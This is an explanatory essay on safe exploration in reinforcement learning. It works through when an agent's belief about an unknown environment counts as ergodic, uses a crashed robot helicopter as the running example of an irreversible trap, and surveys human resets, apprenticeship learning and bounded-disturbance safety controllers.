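If the agent always takes action 0, its value is 0.5. Suppose that it instead tries action 1 once at the very beginning, and returns to action 0 for good if this pays nothing. With probability ¼, action 1 already pays and the agent has a value of 1. Otherwise it loses the first step's reward and has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The total is

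0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore at the start. Now suppose that it tries action 1 at time 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting time up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Even if the agent assumes that it will get a value of 1 in all the remaining cases, one more try at any later time is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

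which is less than the 0.5 that it gets from action 0. It never tries action 1 again.

The agent misses out on reward as a result if action 1 starts to yield reward at time 1,000, because it will go on collecting ½ per step for ever when it could have had 1. This example contains no danger, and the agent stops exploring only because another try would sacrifice too much reward. In a dangerous environment, the same calculation can keep an agent alive, and Cohen and colleagues regard it as reasonable behaviour. How much safety it provides depends on the agent's beliefs and the rewards. Suppose an untried action either destroys the agent, so that it earns nothing more, or yields 1 per step for ever, while the alternative yields a certain ½ per step. A Bayes-optimal agent will try the action whenever it puts the probability of destruction below 50%.

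## When a belief about an unknown environment is ergodic

A Bayes-optimal agent decides whether to risk an action by weighing the probability it assigns to being destroyed. It doesn't know which MDP it is in, so it can't use a definition of ergodicity for a single MDP to determine whether its mistakes are reversible. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define ergodicity for the agent's belief.

A belief gives each possible MDP a weight. After each transition, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of every MDP by the probability of the observed outcome in that MDP, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Planning with a belief is a compromise between planning with the single best estimate of the environment and guarding against every MDP consistent with the observations. In the toy helicopter with a 1% crash risk, ten practice steps usually pass without a crash. An agent that relies on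 its best estimate would then put the risk at zero and conclude that practising is harmless. An agent that guards against every remaining MDP would never try anything new, because any untried action might lead to a trap.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives two main reasons for using beliefs. Beliefs let the agent choose actions according to how uncertain it is, and they provide a way to build in prior knowledge. The second reason matters more where there are traps. In the Heaven or Hell problem, for example, no data can help the agent choose its first action.

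### The condition symbol by symbol

Moldovan and Abbeel call a belief β ergodic if, for every pair of states s and s′, there is a policy πᵣ such that

E_β E^P_(s, πᵣ) [B_s′] = 1.

B_s′ is 1 if the agent reaches state s′ at some finite time and 0 otherwise. P stands for the transition probabilities, with a capital letter because they are now random. Since B_s′ is always 0 or 1, the inner expectation is the probability, for a fixed P, that an agent starting in s and following πᵣ ever reaches s′. The outer expectation, E_β, averages that probability over the MDPs in the belief, according to their weights, and the condition requires this average to be exactly 1.

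The order of the symbols matters in two ways. First, the policy comes before the average, so the same πᵣ must be used in every MDP in the belief. πᵣ can depend on what the agent observes, but not on which MDP is the true one.

Second, the true MDP stays the same for the whole run. Suppose that a wreck is permanent with probability 0.99, and that otherwise a repair crew has a 1% chance of fixing it at each step. The agent then has a 1% chance of ever getting out. Planners often replace the belief with its mean MDP as a shortcut, averaging each transition probability over the belief. *EUBRL* (2025) describes this as a simple and effective alternative to full Bayesian planning, which is usually intractable. In the mean MDP, the wreck has a 0.01% chance of repair at every step, so the agent gets out with probability one. The mean MDP is therefore communicating even though the belief is not ergodic.

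### One policy for every MDP in the belief

If the sets of states and actions are finite, a belief is ergodic exactly when it assigns probability one to the communicating MDPs. Moldovan and Abbeel rely on this without proof when they draw a conclusion from their formula for the case where "the MDP is ergodic with probability one under the belief". The following proof is not from their paper.

Suppose first that almost every MDP in the belief is communicating, meaning that all the others together have a weight of zero. Let πᵣ be the policy that chooses uniformly at random among the actions at every step. As argued earlier, this policy reaches every state of any finite communicating MDP with probability one. It doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the same policy works in all of these MDPs. The inner expectation is therefore 1 for almost every P, and its average over the belief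 is also 1.

Suppose that the condition holds, and take any pair s and s′ with its policy πᵣ. The probability of reaching s′ cannot exceed 1 in any MDP, so it can average 1 only if it equals 1 in all of them except a set with total weight zero. An MDP with N states has N(N − 1) such pairs, and finitely many sets of weight zero still have weight zero when combined. In every MDP outside these sets, the agent can get from any state to any other, so the MDP is communicating.

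*Remote Tracking with State-Dependent Sensing in Pull-Based Systems* (2025) uses the same random policy in a single MDP to prove that a problem of choosing which sensor to query is communicating. When the agent has only a belief about the environment, the policy is also useful because the agent doesn't need to know the way back. This advantage disappears if the belief includes traps, because a wrong guess about the way back can then leave the agent stuck permanently.

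The proof also requires a finite number of states. In an infinite three-dimensional grid, an agent can walk from any cell to any other, but if it moves at random, it has only about a 34% chance of ever reaching a given neighbouring cell.

Acting at random can also be extremely slow. Suppose a corridor takes 20 correct moves to walk through. In each cell, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, and the agent does not know which is which. An agent acting at random needs about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the end, while one that remembers its mistakes needs at most 230. Both policies satisfy the formula, since it requires only that the agent eventually arrives.

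### A weight of one in a billion

For the toy helicopter, ergodicity depends on whether the agent can get from the crashed state back to the ground. Suppose the belief gives weight w to the MDP in which a crash is permanent, and 1 − w to one with a repair crew. No policy gets the helicopter back to the ground in the first MDP, but waiting gets it there with probability one in the second, so the best average probability any policy can achieve is 1 − w. This is 0.999999999 if w is one in a billion, and 0 if w is 1. Both averages are below 1, so neither belief is ergodic, although hardly anyone would accept the same risks under both.

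The condition applies to every pair of states, so it also covers states that the agent can never enter, such as the wall with a hole in Breakout. If that wall is in the state set, a belief that includes the real game is not ergodic, even though the player is in no danger.

The condition applies to the agent's belief, not to the actual environment. An agent that is certain there is a repair crew has an ergodic belief even if there is no crew and it would be stuck permanently after a crash. If the crew exists but the agent slightly doubts it, the belief is not ergodic, even though every crash is reversible.

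Bayes' rule multiplies existing weights, so an MDP with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the agent observes. An ergodic belief therefore stays ergodic after any observation that the agent considered possible. If the agent starts with even a tiny doubt about ergodicity, it can learn that it is trapped. For example, if w is one in a billion and the crew has a 1% chance of success per step, the agent considers a permanent wreck as likely as not after about 2,060 steps without repair. A single repair would prove that the crew exists and make the belief ergodic.

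However, the agent has to crash to see a repair. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes a similar choice between an exploratory action, which reveals which of two models is true, and a safe action, which returns the agent to its starting state and leaves its belief unchanged. An agent that always judges actions by their value in the worse cases may keep choosing the safe one, in which case its regret grows linearly. Similarly, an agent that stays on the ground may never learn whether a wreck can be repaired.

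An agent can also decline to assign a probability to such a doubt. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses ordinary probabilities within a family of safe worlds and within a family of risky ones, but assigns no probability to either family as a whole. When most worlds were risky and the Bayesian agents' prior reflected this, this agent behaved almost exactly like a Bayesian agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward. In a relatively safe setting, it had much higher regret than the Bayesian agents.

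### Dirichlet beliefs and the length of the way back

Many beliefs used in practice are automatically ergodic. The Dirichlet distribution is the usual choice for unknown transition probabilities. As *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) explains, it represents the agent's knowledge as a count for each possible outcome of an action. The expected probability of an outcome is its count divided by the sum of the counts. Each time the agent observes an outcome, it adds one to that outcome's count. The starting counts express prior knowledge and need not be whole numbers. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) gives each state-action pair an independent Dirichlet distribution.

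If all starting counts are positive, almost every MDP in the belief gives every transition a positive probability. With three outcomes, for example, the possible sets of probabilities form a triangle. Those that include a zero lie on its edges, which have no area, so the belief gives them no weight. In almost every MDP in the belief, the agent can therefore get from any state to any other in a single step with positive probability. Such an MDP is communicating, and even ergodic in the textbook sense, under every policy. The belief also gives a crashed aircraft some chance of flying again, and this chance stays positive however many steps the agent spends in the crashed state. If a crash is really permanent, the belief gives the true MDP no weight, though the agent's estimates can still come arbitrarily close to it.

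With independent Dirichlet distributions, a designer can rule out a transition by leaving it out of the distribution. All the remaining transitions are possible in almost every MDP in the belief, so the communicating MDPs have a total weight of either one or zero. Such a belief therefore cannot express doubt about whether the agent can return to a state it has left.

They can express doubt about how long it takes. Suppose that the crashed state has a starting count of 0.1 for each of its three outcomes (ground, air and crashed) and that the agent's actions there make no difference. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024) uses starting counts of 0.1 in its experiments. The helicopter figures here come from standard formulas for the distribution, not from that paper. At first, the agent expects to leave the wreck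 on the next step with probability 0.2/0.3, or about 67%. After 1,000 steps in the wreck, this falls to 0.2/1000.3, or about 1 in 5,000, and the median further wait is about 31,000 steps. If the agent is still in the wreck after those steps, the median further wait is about a million.

The average wait is infinite from the start. If the chance of leaving is q per step, the agent waits 1/q steps on average, and this belief gives so much weight to values of q near zero that the average of 1/q diverges. With starting counts of 1, the average wait is finite, and after n steps in the wreck it is n + 2 more steps. The prior therefore largely determines how long the agent expects to wait, but the belief is ergodic in both cases.

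The table compares four beliefs about the wreck by the chance they give of getting out within the next 10,000 steps.

| Belief about the wreck | Ergodic | Chance of leaving within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| permanent for certain | no | 0 |
| permanent with probability 10⁻⁹, otherwise a 1% chance of repair per step | no | 0.999999999 |
| a 10⁻¹² chance of repair per step for certain | yes | 0.00000001 |
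| Dirichlet with starting counts of 0.1, after 1,000 steps in the wreck | yes | about 0.38 |

Anyone who needed the helicopter back would choose the second belief over the third, even though only the third is ergodic. The condition is therefore too weak as well as too strict, because it accepts a way back of any length. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their framework also supports a stricter form of ergodicity, in which the agent must be able to return within a fixed number of steps with a chosen probability.

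Independence between states causes a further problem. Under independent Dirichlet distributions, nothing the agent observes on the ground or in the air affects its belief about the crashed state, so it can learn about crashes only by crashing. Moldovan and Abbeel allow transition probabilities to be correlated across states. They write that safe exploration usually requires this, because the agent must be able to learn about actions before it tries them.

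In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves over a grid of squares whose heights range from 1 to 5, each equally likely. It can step down any drop but can climb only one level at a time. When the agent sees the height of a neighbouring square, it learns which moves into and out of that square are possible without having to enter it. The belief that all heights are equally likely includes worlds with traps. In a world of two squares, the heights differ by more than one level in 12 of the 25 equally likely cases, so the belief assigns 48% probability to MDPs that are not communicating.

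The condition refers only to states of the environment because it could fail even in a harmless environment if it also covered the agent's beliefs. Full Bayesian planning treats the state and the belief together as the state of a larger problem, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. With Dirichlet counts, every step adds one to some count, so the agent never returns to an earlier combination of state and counts. The larger problem is therefore not communicating, even if the environment is a maze in which the agent can get from any position to any other.

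### The prior in Thompson sampling theory

Research on Thompson sampling makes a similar assumption about beliefs but adds a limit that Moldovan and Abbeel's formula lacks. In *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017) analyse a version of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws a new MDP from its belief when it has doubled its visits to some state-action pair, or when the current episode outlasts the previous one. The agent isn't reset between episodes, so it continues from its current state.

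Their guarantee concerns Bayesian regret, which is an average over runs and also over true MDPs drawn from the prior, the agent's initial belief. For S states, A actions and costs between 0 and 1, it is at most

(H + 1) · √(2SAT · log T) + 49 · H · S · √(AT · log(AT)).

H comes from their assumption that every MDP in the prior's support is weakly communicating and has a span, measured here in cost, of at most H.

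The proof uses both parts of the assumption. In a weakly communicating MDP, the best long-run average is the same from every state, so a single number is enough to compare a sampled MDP with the true one. Given the data so far, the sampled and the true MDP have the same probability distribution, so their best long-run averages agree on average. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this does not make the two models equal. The remaining terms include the advantage or disadvantage of the state in which each episode ends. Within an episode, these differences cancel except for the first and last states, which leaves at most H per episode. Ouyang and colleagues show that there are at most √(2SAT · log T) episodes, so the total stays small compared with T. If H is infinite, the bound is infinite too.

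This assumption is looser than ergodicity of the belief because it allows states that the agent leaves and never sees again, but stricter because it requires one limit on the span for all MDPs in the prior. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) makes nearly the same assumption and explicitly requires it to hold with probability one. Provodin and colleagues require the MDPs to be communicating and put a common limit on their diameter.

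Fruit and colleagues object that many ordinary priors violate the limit. Their example has two states, with rewards of 0 and 1 per step. The agent has no choices and switches states with probability θ at each step. If θ is positive, the agent spends half its time in each state in the long run, wherever it starts. But starting in the better state gives it an advantage of 1/(2θ) in total reward. This advantage is the span, which is 50 when θ = 0.01 and grows without bound as θ approaches zero.

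Now suppose the prior is a smooth distribution over θ that gives every positive value some density. The agent can move between the two states in almost every MDP in this prior, so the belief is ergodic. But for any limit H, the span exceeds H with positive probability. If θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the span, 1/(2θ), is at least 1,000 with probability 1/2,000. The average span is also infinite under this prior, so using it instead of the maximum would not help.

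Fruit and colleagues expect the same problem whenever the prior includes MDPs arbitrarily close to one in which the best long-run reward depends on the starting state. They add that a prior over finitely many MDPs cannot have this property, but a Dirichlet prior most likely will. They conjecture that repairing the proof for priors that do would require major changes and new arguments. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their algorithm does not need to know H. Its guarantee, however, still needs a prior that excludes large spans. In the two-state example, a designer could exclude all values of θ below 0.01, which gives H = 50, but would have to know in advance that the agent never has to wait more than 100 steps on average to change states.

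Despite this objection, Provodin and colleagues still make the assumption, calling it mild and writing that a Dirichlet prior can support it. Such a prior does make almost every MDP communicating, but it sets no common limit on the diameter, so their theorem does not cover the prior they use. The gap is in the proof, and the algorithm may still learn well. In their experiments on three small grid worlds, it had lower regret on its main objective than the algorithms they compared it with. Those environments were fixed in advance rather than drawn from the prior, and they conjecture that their bound also holds in that setting.

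Even when the assumption holds, Bayesian regret is an average over the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that an algorithm with low Bayesian regret may still do badly in particular hard MDPs. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) gives a sampling-based algorithm whose regret bound holds for every communicating MDP. The assumption is then about the environment itself rather than the belief about it, and an environment in which a helicopter can crash permanently still violates it.

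## Why a crashed helicopter does not recover on its own

Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of an agent that flies a robot helicopter. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, by Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, describes the four controls such an agent has. Two tilt the helicopter forwards, backwards or sideways, one turns it using the tail rotor, and one changes the angle of the main blades and therefore the lift. After a crash that breaks the rotor, the agent may still be able to send all four control signals, and it may know exactly what went wrong. But no sequence of signals can repair the rotor, so the crashed state is a trap that the agent cannot leave.

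Some collisions are much less serious. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a physical one-tenth-scale car to drive, with no human help after training began. When the car collides, a second policy returns it to a state from which it can drive. Standard methods for this kind of learning treat a collision as the end of the run when they estimate future reward, so they assume the car can earn nothing afterwards. Honda and colleagues argue that this acts as a hidden penalty. Their method instead counts the collision and recovery as one long transition and continues from there, which is right for the car because it resumes driving. For a helicopter with a broken rotor, it is accurate to assume that no more reward will follow.

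### Recovery by the agent and repair by people

Whether a helicopter crash is reversible depends on whether the model of the environment includes people who can repair the helicopter. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, call an environment reversible only if it is ergodic in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense, and give two ways to include human help in an MDP.

In the first, a person puts the environment back in a starting state with probability κ at every step, whatever the agent does. If ρ is the distribution of starting states, the transition probabilities become

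p̃(s′ | s, a) = (1 − κ) p(s′ | s, a) + κ ρ(s′).

If the toy helicopter starts on the ground, this works like the repair crew in the earlier example, and the MDP is communicating for any κ between 0 and 1, however small.

In the second, the agent has an extra action that calls for help. Each call uses up part of a fixed budget, and training ends when the budget is gone. The remaining budget is part of the state, because it determines what help the agent can still get. The budget never increases, so after one call the agent cannot return to any earlier state. The MDP is therefore not communicating, even if the crew succeeds every time it comes.

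| What the model includes | Way out of the crashed state | Communicating |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's own controls | none | no |
| a crew that comes unasked with probability κ per step | after 1/κ steps on average | yes |
| a crew that comes whenever the agent asks | one call | yes |
| a crew that comes until the budget runs out | one call, while the money lasts | no |

The helicopter and the crash are the same in all four rows. A researcher who assumes ergodicity and one who uses the helicopter as a counterexample may therefore agree on all the physical facts and disagree only about what the environment includes.

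Sharma and colleagues also consider how often people have to step in. Standard experiments reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, typically every few seconds or minutes. Sharma and colleagues think people could reasonably reset it every few hours or days (100,000 to 1,000,000 steps). In their simulated tests, both standard methods and methods designed to work without resets struggled when resets were rare, and often got stuck.

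### Cost, delay and harm to others

Adding a repair crew to the model can bring the helicopter within the scope of the learning guarantees, but it hides things that matter to the helicopter's owner. If the toy agent practises 500 times at a 1% crash risk and a crew repairs the helicopter after every crash, it will crash five times on average. If each repair takes 1,000 steps, the regret includes the reward lost over about 5,000 steps, but not the price of five rotors unless the designer subtracts that from the reward. Ergodicity also does not limit how long the owner has to wait for a repair.

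A crash can also hurt someone. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) defines an error state as one that ends the agent's control with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or "any external entities". Models of a helicopter usually describe its state by its position, orientation and speeds. If the helicopter hits a bystander and a crew then puts it back on the pad, repaired, all of these variables return to their old values, so nothing irreversible has happened in the model. If the designer adds the bystander's health to the state and the injury is permanent, the MDP is not communicating, even if the crew can always repair the helicopter.

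### Breakage, one-way terrain and empty tanks

A machine can get stuck without breaking. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of skiers, who avoid going down into a valley that has no lift back up. A skier at the bottom is unhurt and can still ski, but cannot get back to the top. A robot arm can get stuck in the same way if it pushes an object off a table. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, use this as their main example of an irreversible state, which they define as one no longer connected to the agent's starting states.

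Prior knowledge or good sensors make one-way terrain easier to avoid than a chance rotor failure. A skier can see on the map that the valley has no lift, but a rotor may fail during a manoeuvre that has gone well many times.

Once an agent enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too. This is true of all traps, and Xie and colleagues use it to save human labour. A person reviewing a run can find the first irreversible state by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. For a run of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 checks.

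Every moment of flight uses fuel, and Moldovan and Abbeel mention low fuel as a reason to recall the helicopter. If the state includes the fuel level and nobody refills the tank, the agent can never return to an earlier state after flying, so the MDP is not communicating even if the helicopter is unbreakable. If the designer leaves fuel out of the state, the model may count as ergodic, but it will be wrong when the tank runs dry. A useful safety requirement therefore has to be defined as returning to a place, such as the landing pad, with some fuel left, rather than returning to exactly the same state.

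### How a novice pilot explores

People learn to fly model helicopters without a guarantee that every mistake is reversible. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice slowly spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, then quickly puts it back down. After a few repetitions, the novice goes a little higher and tries the controls for roll, pitch and yaw. Until they are more skilled, they keep the helicopter low enough that it would land safely if they shut it down.

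Shutting down is a return policy the pilot already knows. It works even if the pilot has misjudged the other controls, so the pilot can learn what they do by trying them. Similarly, a learner driver can practise skids in a wide open space because there is nothing to hit.

A more skilled pilot can recover from more situations. Abbeel, Coates and Ng, in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, report that their helicopters performed auto-rotation landings, in which air flowing up through the blades drives the rotor in place of the engine. This lets a helicopter survive an engine failure well above the height at which a novice practises. An engine failure at that height is therefore not a trap by definition, because a policy for landing safely exists, but a novice who does not know that policy will still crash.

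### Learning from a pilot instead of exploring

Seven years before the paper on safe exploration, Abbeel and Ng (2005) had already argued in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual exploration methods were unsuitable for helicopters. They criticised E³, an algorithm by Kearns and Singh that preceded R-MAX and also steers the agent towards whatever it has not yet modelled well. On a helicopter, that would include flying in ways that lead to a crash, and in a chemical plant it might cause an explosion. Their own first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring the machine's limits by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges. The strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

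They propose apprenticeship learning, in which the agent starts from a teacher's demonstrations:

1. A teacher performs the task several times, and the agent records the states and actions.
2. The agent fits a model to all the data so far and finds a near-optimal policy for that model.
3. The agent tries this policy on the real system. If it does about as well as the teacher, the agent stops. Otherwise it adds the new data and goes back to step 2.

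Each test flight is the agent's best attempt at the task given the current model, so it never tries an action just to see what happens.

Abbeel and Ng prove that, with high probability, this procedure ends with a policy at most a chosen amount worse than the teacher's. The number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the problem, which means the number of states and actions in a finite MDP, or the number of state and control variables in a continuous system of a certain linear form. The proof relies on a lemma about how far a model can misjudge a policy. Suppose that a trial lasts H steps with rewards of at most Rmax, that the model's transition probabilities are within d of the true ones wherever it is accurate, and that the policy leaves this accurate part with probability at most η. The model's estimate of the policy's total reward is then wrong by at most

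H² · d · Rmax + η · H · Rmax.

With H = 100, Rmax = 1, d = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, the error is at most 2, out of a total reward of up to about 100, even if the model is completely wrong about everything the policy rarely does.

After enough demonstrations, the model is accurate for whatever the teacher often does, so it gives the teacher's policy roughly the right value. The agent's new policy is near-optimal in the model, so its value there is at least about as high as the teacher's. If it does much worse in a real flight, the model must be wrong about something the new policy does fairly often, and the flight provides data to correct that error. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate everywhere that matters. The teacher does not have to be good, but the guarantee is only relative to the teacher's performance.

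The theorem does not rule out crashes. The proof assumes a reset between trials, since each trial ends after H steps and the next begins from a starting state. A failed test flight may well be a crash, and a polynomial number of failures can still be large. The case for safety rests on experience. Abbeel and Ng report that none of the dozens of policies they had flown ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as their pilot had done.

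In real flights, the procedure never needed more than three iterations, far fewer than a worst-case bound would suggest. Abbeel and colleagues used it for the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed, and for two kinds of funnel, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle while pitched steeply. The first model was good enough for the flips and rolls, although it came from five minutes of flight data in which the helicopter was never upside down. The funnels took two iterations.

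The team also relied on human judgement to keep dangerous policies off the helicopter. They tried to infer weights for the reward's 24 terms from a pilot's flight, but the weights their algorithm suggested were often unsafe to fly, so they adjusted them by hand. In the later work on aerobatics, Abbeel and colleagues could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in under an hour. They collected about ten demonstrations, typically used the best five, and reused a basic model built from 20 minutes of flight data. The method depends on an expert who can already fly, and who may have crashed a few helicopters while learning.

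### Crashes in a hovering simulator

García and Fernández let the agent explore, but only near behaviour it already knows to be safe. In one of their tests, a simulated helicopter has to hover near a fixed point in the wind for 6,000 steps. It counts as crashed, and the episode ends, if it drifts more than 20 metres away, moves faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, spins faster than two turns per second, or tilts more than 30 degrees from its target orientation.

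The PI-SRL algorithm first copies a safe but mediocre controller by storing examples of what it does in different states. It then adds random noise of size σ to the stored actions and keeps the changes that lead to good episodes. If the helicopter enters a state that is too far from any stored example, the original controller takes over until the helicopter returns to a familiar state.

The experiment compared PI-SRL with two other methods over 5,000 episodes, with results averaged over ten runs. One was an evolutionary method that had won a 2009 competition on this task. The other was a risk-sensitive method that learns how likely each state is to lead to a crash and weighs this against reward. Rewards are negative because they measure the distance from perfect hovering. The table shows the reported totals divided by 5,000.

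| Method | Crashes | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PI-SRL, σ = 0 or 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | worse than in the next row |
| PI-SRL, σ = 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | about −36,000 |
| PI-SRL, σ = 9 × 10⁻³ | a low number | about −15,100 |
| Evolutionary method | significantly more than PI-SRL | about −14,300 |
| Risk-sensitive method, all settings | more than PI-SRL | worse than PI-SRL at σ = 9 × 10⁻³ |

The original controller scored about −78,000, so PI-SRL more than halved the loss without crashing. It could not get close to the best result without some crashes. The trade-off was worse in a simulated parking task, where the setting with the highest reward led to an average of 78.8 collisions in 500 attempts.

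The zeros also depend on conditions staying the same. In the parking task, García and Fernández tripled the random noise in the car's controls after the copying phase, and the car then kept hitting the wall even with σ = 0, when it was not exploring.

The results of the other two methods depend on starting each episode with an intact helicopter, even after a crash. The risk-sensitive method has to crash repeatedly to learn which states are dangerous, and at its more cautious settings it became much safer only after about 3,000 episodes. The evolutionary method's crashes all came early in learning, so a single real helicopter would not have survived to use the good policy it found later. Flying time would also be a problem, since 5,000 full episodes would take over 800 hours if each step lasted a tenth of a second, the interval at which Abbeel and colleagues' controllers sent commands.

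### How much help real robots need

In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured how often people had to step in during repeated trials on a real robot. Their small, self-built arm moves a cube from a table to a tray and back, so each task resets the other. In five sessions in October 2026, the arm made 79 valid attempts, of which 58 succeeded, and people stepped in 11 times. That is about once every five minutes of robot time, including visits to set up the cube at the start of a session.

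The 51 minutes of robot time exclude the time people spent helping, which Telrandhe and Sharma recorded separately with the clock paused. In the two sessions where the arm signalled for help after two failures in a row, people spent 10.4 seconds helping per success, or about 218 seconds in all. A single repair took 130 of those seconds, so the average depends heavily on rare, long interventions, and five sessions are too few to estimate it well. Telrandhe and Sharma also counted wear, which they approximated by adding up the movement of the joints.

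The arm practised with fixed policies and did not learn from its attempts. A learning agent would also try actions that are worse than its current best, so it might need more help. In simulation, Xie and colleagues' algorithm needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier algorithms. On real hardware, a robot hand cited by Telrandhe and Sharma trained for over 60 hours without human resets, and Honda and colleagues' car needed no help once training had begun. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than a leading earlier method on five tasks with a real arm, but these were corrections during the task, not resets.

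Machines are also taking over some of the resetting. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes AI coding agents that write reset routines for robots, such as one that pulls a graphics card out of its slot and positions it for the next attempt. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) mentions a system in which one robot resets another while it learns. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), if such a reset fails and nobody notices, the next trial starts from the wrong state and its data enter training under a false label. Even when the graphics card routine works, it only moves a part back into place, which would not repair a helicopter's broken rotor head.

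## Why ergodicity with probability one is too strict

If nobody repairs a broken rotor, an agent that must be certain of getting home has to avoid every action that could break one. Moldovan and Abbeel call this requirement "too restrictive for most environments", because there is typically a very small chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks the system. Their argument takes up a single sentence. Written out, it has three premises:

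1. Any useful operation of the machine has some nonzero probability of breaking it.
2. A broken machine cannot get back to its home state.
3. The agent may follow only policies from which it can get home with probability exactly one.

It follows that no useful policy is allowed, so the agent must never start.

In the toy helicopter example, unlike with a real helicopter, waiting, taking off and landing always succeed. The agent may therefore fly up and down for ever, but it may not practise even once, whether the crash risk ε is 1% or one in a trillion. If taking off also carries a tiny risk, the agent has to stay on the ground. If a storm might wreck the helicopter while it is parked, no policy meets the requirement, so the requirement no longer gives the agent a reason to prefer waiting to practising.

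Moldovan and Abbeel presented an earlier version of their work, with the same title, in a 2011 workshop paper. In that version, if no policy is safe enough, the agent ignores exploration and makes itself as safe as it can. They also write that they are willing to accept a low probability of crashing, since nobody can avoid all accidents.

The second premise fails if the model includes a repair crew that always comes. But a real crew might go out of business or run out of spare parts, and even a small chance of either brings the probability of return below one again.

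### Guarantees against bounded disturbances

Many control engineers would reject the first premise. They assume that disturbances, such as gusts of wind and errors in the model, stay within known bounds, and they compute a region in which a controller can keep the machine despite any disturbance within those bounds. If the assumption holds, no sequence of events can break the machine, so it stays safe with probability one.

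*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a simple example of how much depends on whether the disturbance is bounded. A machine's next position is u + d, where the controller chooses u and d is a random disturbance. The machine is safe as long as its position stays between −1 and 1. If d follows a standard normal distribution, the best choice is always u = 0, but the machine still has about a 32% chance of leaving the safe range at each step and only about a 2% chance of staying in it for ten steps. If the disturbance can never exceed 0.9 in either direction, the same controller keeps the machine safe for ever.

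The bound makes the same difference when the risk is negligible. Suppose the disturbance is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. A disturbance of 1 or more is then ten standard deviations out and has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ per step. At ten steps per second, one occurs on average every 200 trillion years or so. The machine still eventually leaves the safe range with probability one. If the designer declares such disturbances impossible, the probability of staying safe forever jumps from 0 to 1, although no experiment could distinguish the two models.

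*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) states that, in general, a system exposed to unbounded disturbances will eventually leave any bounded set. In *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025) likewise consider it generally impossible to guarantee safety with certainty under unbounded noise.

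There are exceptions in continuous time. In *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, Clark and Fan (2023) prove that one class of controllers keeps a randomly disturbed system safe with probability one, and discuss the role of unlimited control forces in such guarantees. They also disprove a 2021 theorem that another class ensures safety with probability one. Cosner and colleagues add that continuous-time methods generally need a controller that can react almost infinitely fast. A real rotor has a maximum thrust, and its controller can send only a limited number of commands per second.

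The best evidence for the engineers' approach comes from real aircraft. In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) had a quadrotor, a four-rotor helicopter, learn to control its altitude in flight. A second controller protected it against worst-case disturbances, which the system estimated as it flew. The learned controller did better than their hand-tuned one, and the quadrotor stayed safe.

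Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, started a quadrotor in mid-air with an untrained learning controller, which first let it fall. The safety controller took over, applied full thrust, and stopped the fall just above the floor. After about a minute, the learning controller could roughly follow the planned changes in height, and the quadrotor had not crashed.

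These guarantees still depend on the assumed bound. In another experiment, Fisac and colleagues allowed for unmodelled accelerations of up to 2 metres per second squared in either direction, more than enough to cover the errors they knew about. After about 45 seconds of flight, they switched on a fan aimed at the quadrotor. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly in the run without an online check of the model. When the check was running, the system detected that the airflow did not match its predictions and kept the quadrotor away from the affected area. Fisac and colleagues describe the dependence on a valid model as a fundamental limitation of any model-based safety analysis.

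The bound is hard to establish. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (2011) assumes that the modelling error lies within a known bounded set, and calls this "not restrictive in practice" because the error is bounded whenever it is a continuous function of the machine's state and controls, which are themselves bounded. This proves that a bound exists, but not what it is. The paper suggests estimating it from the errors left after fitting the model to data, but those errors reflect only the conditions the data covers. The continuity argument also doesn't cover a rotor that cracks from metal fatigue, because the same position and controls can then lead to different results on different days.

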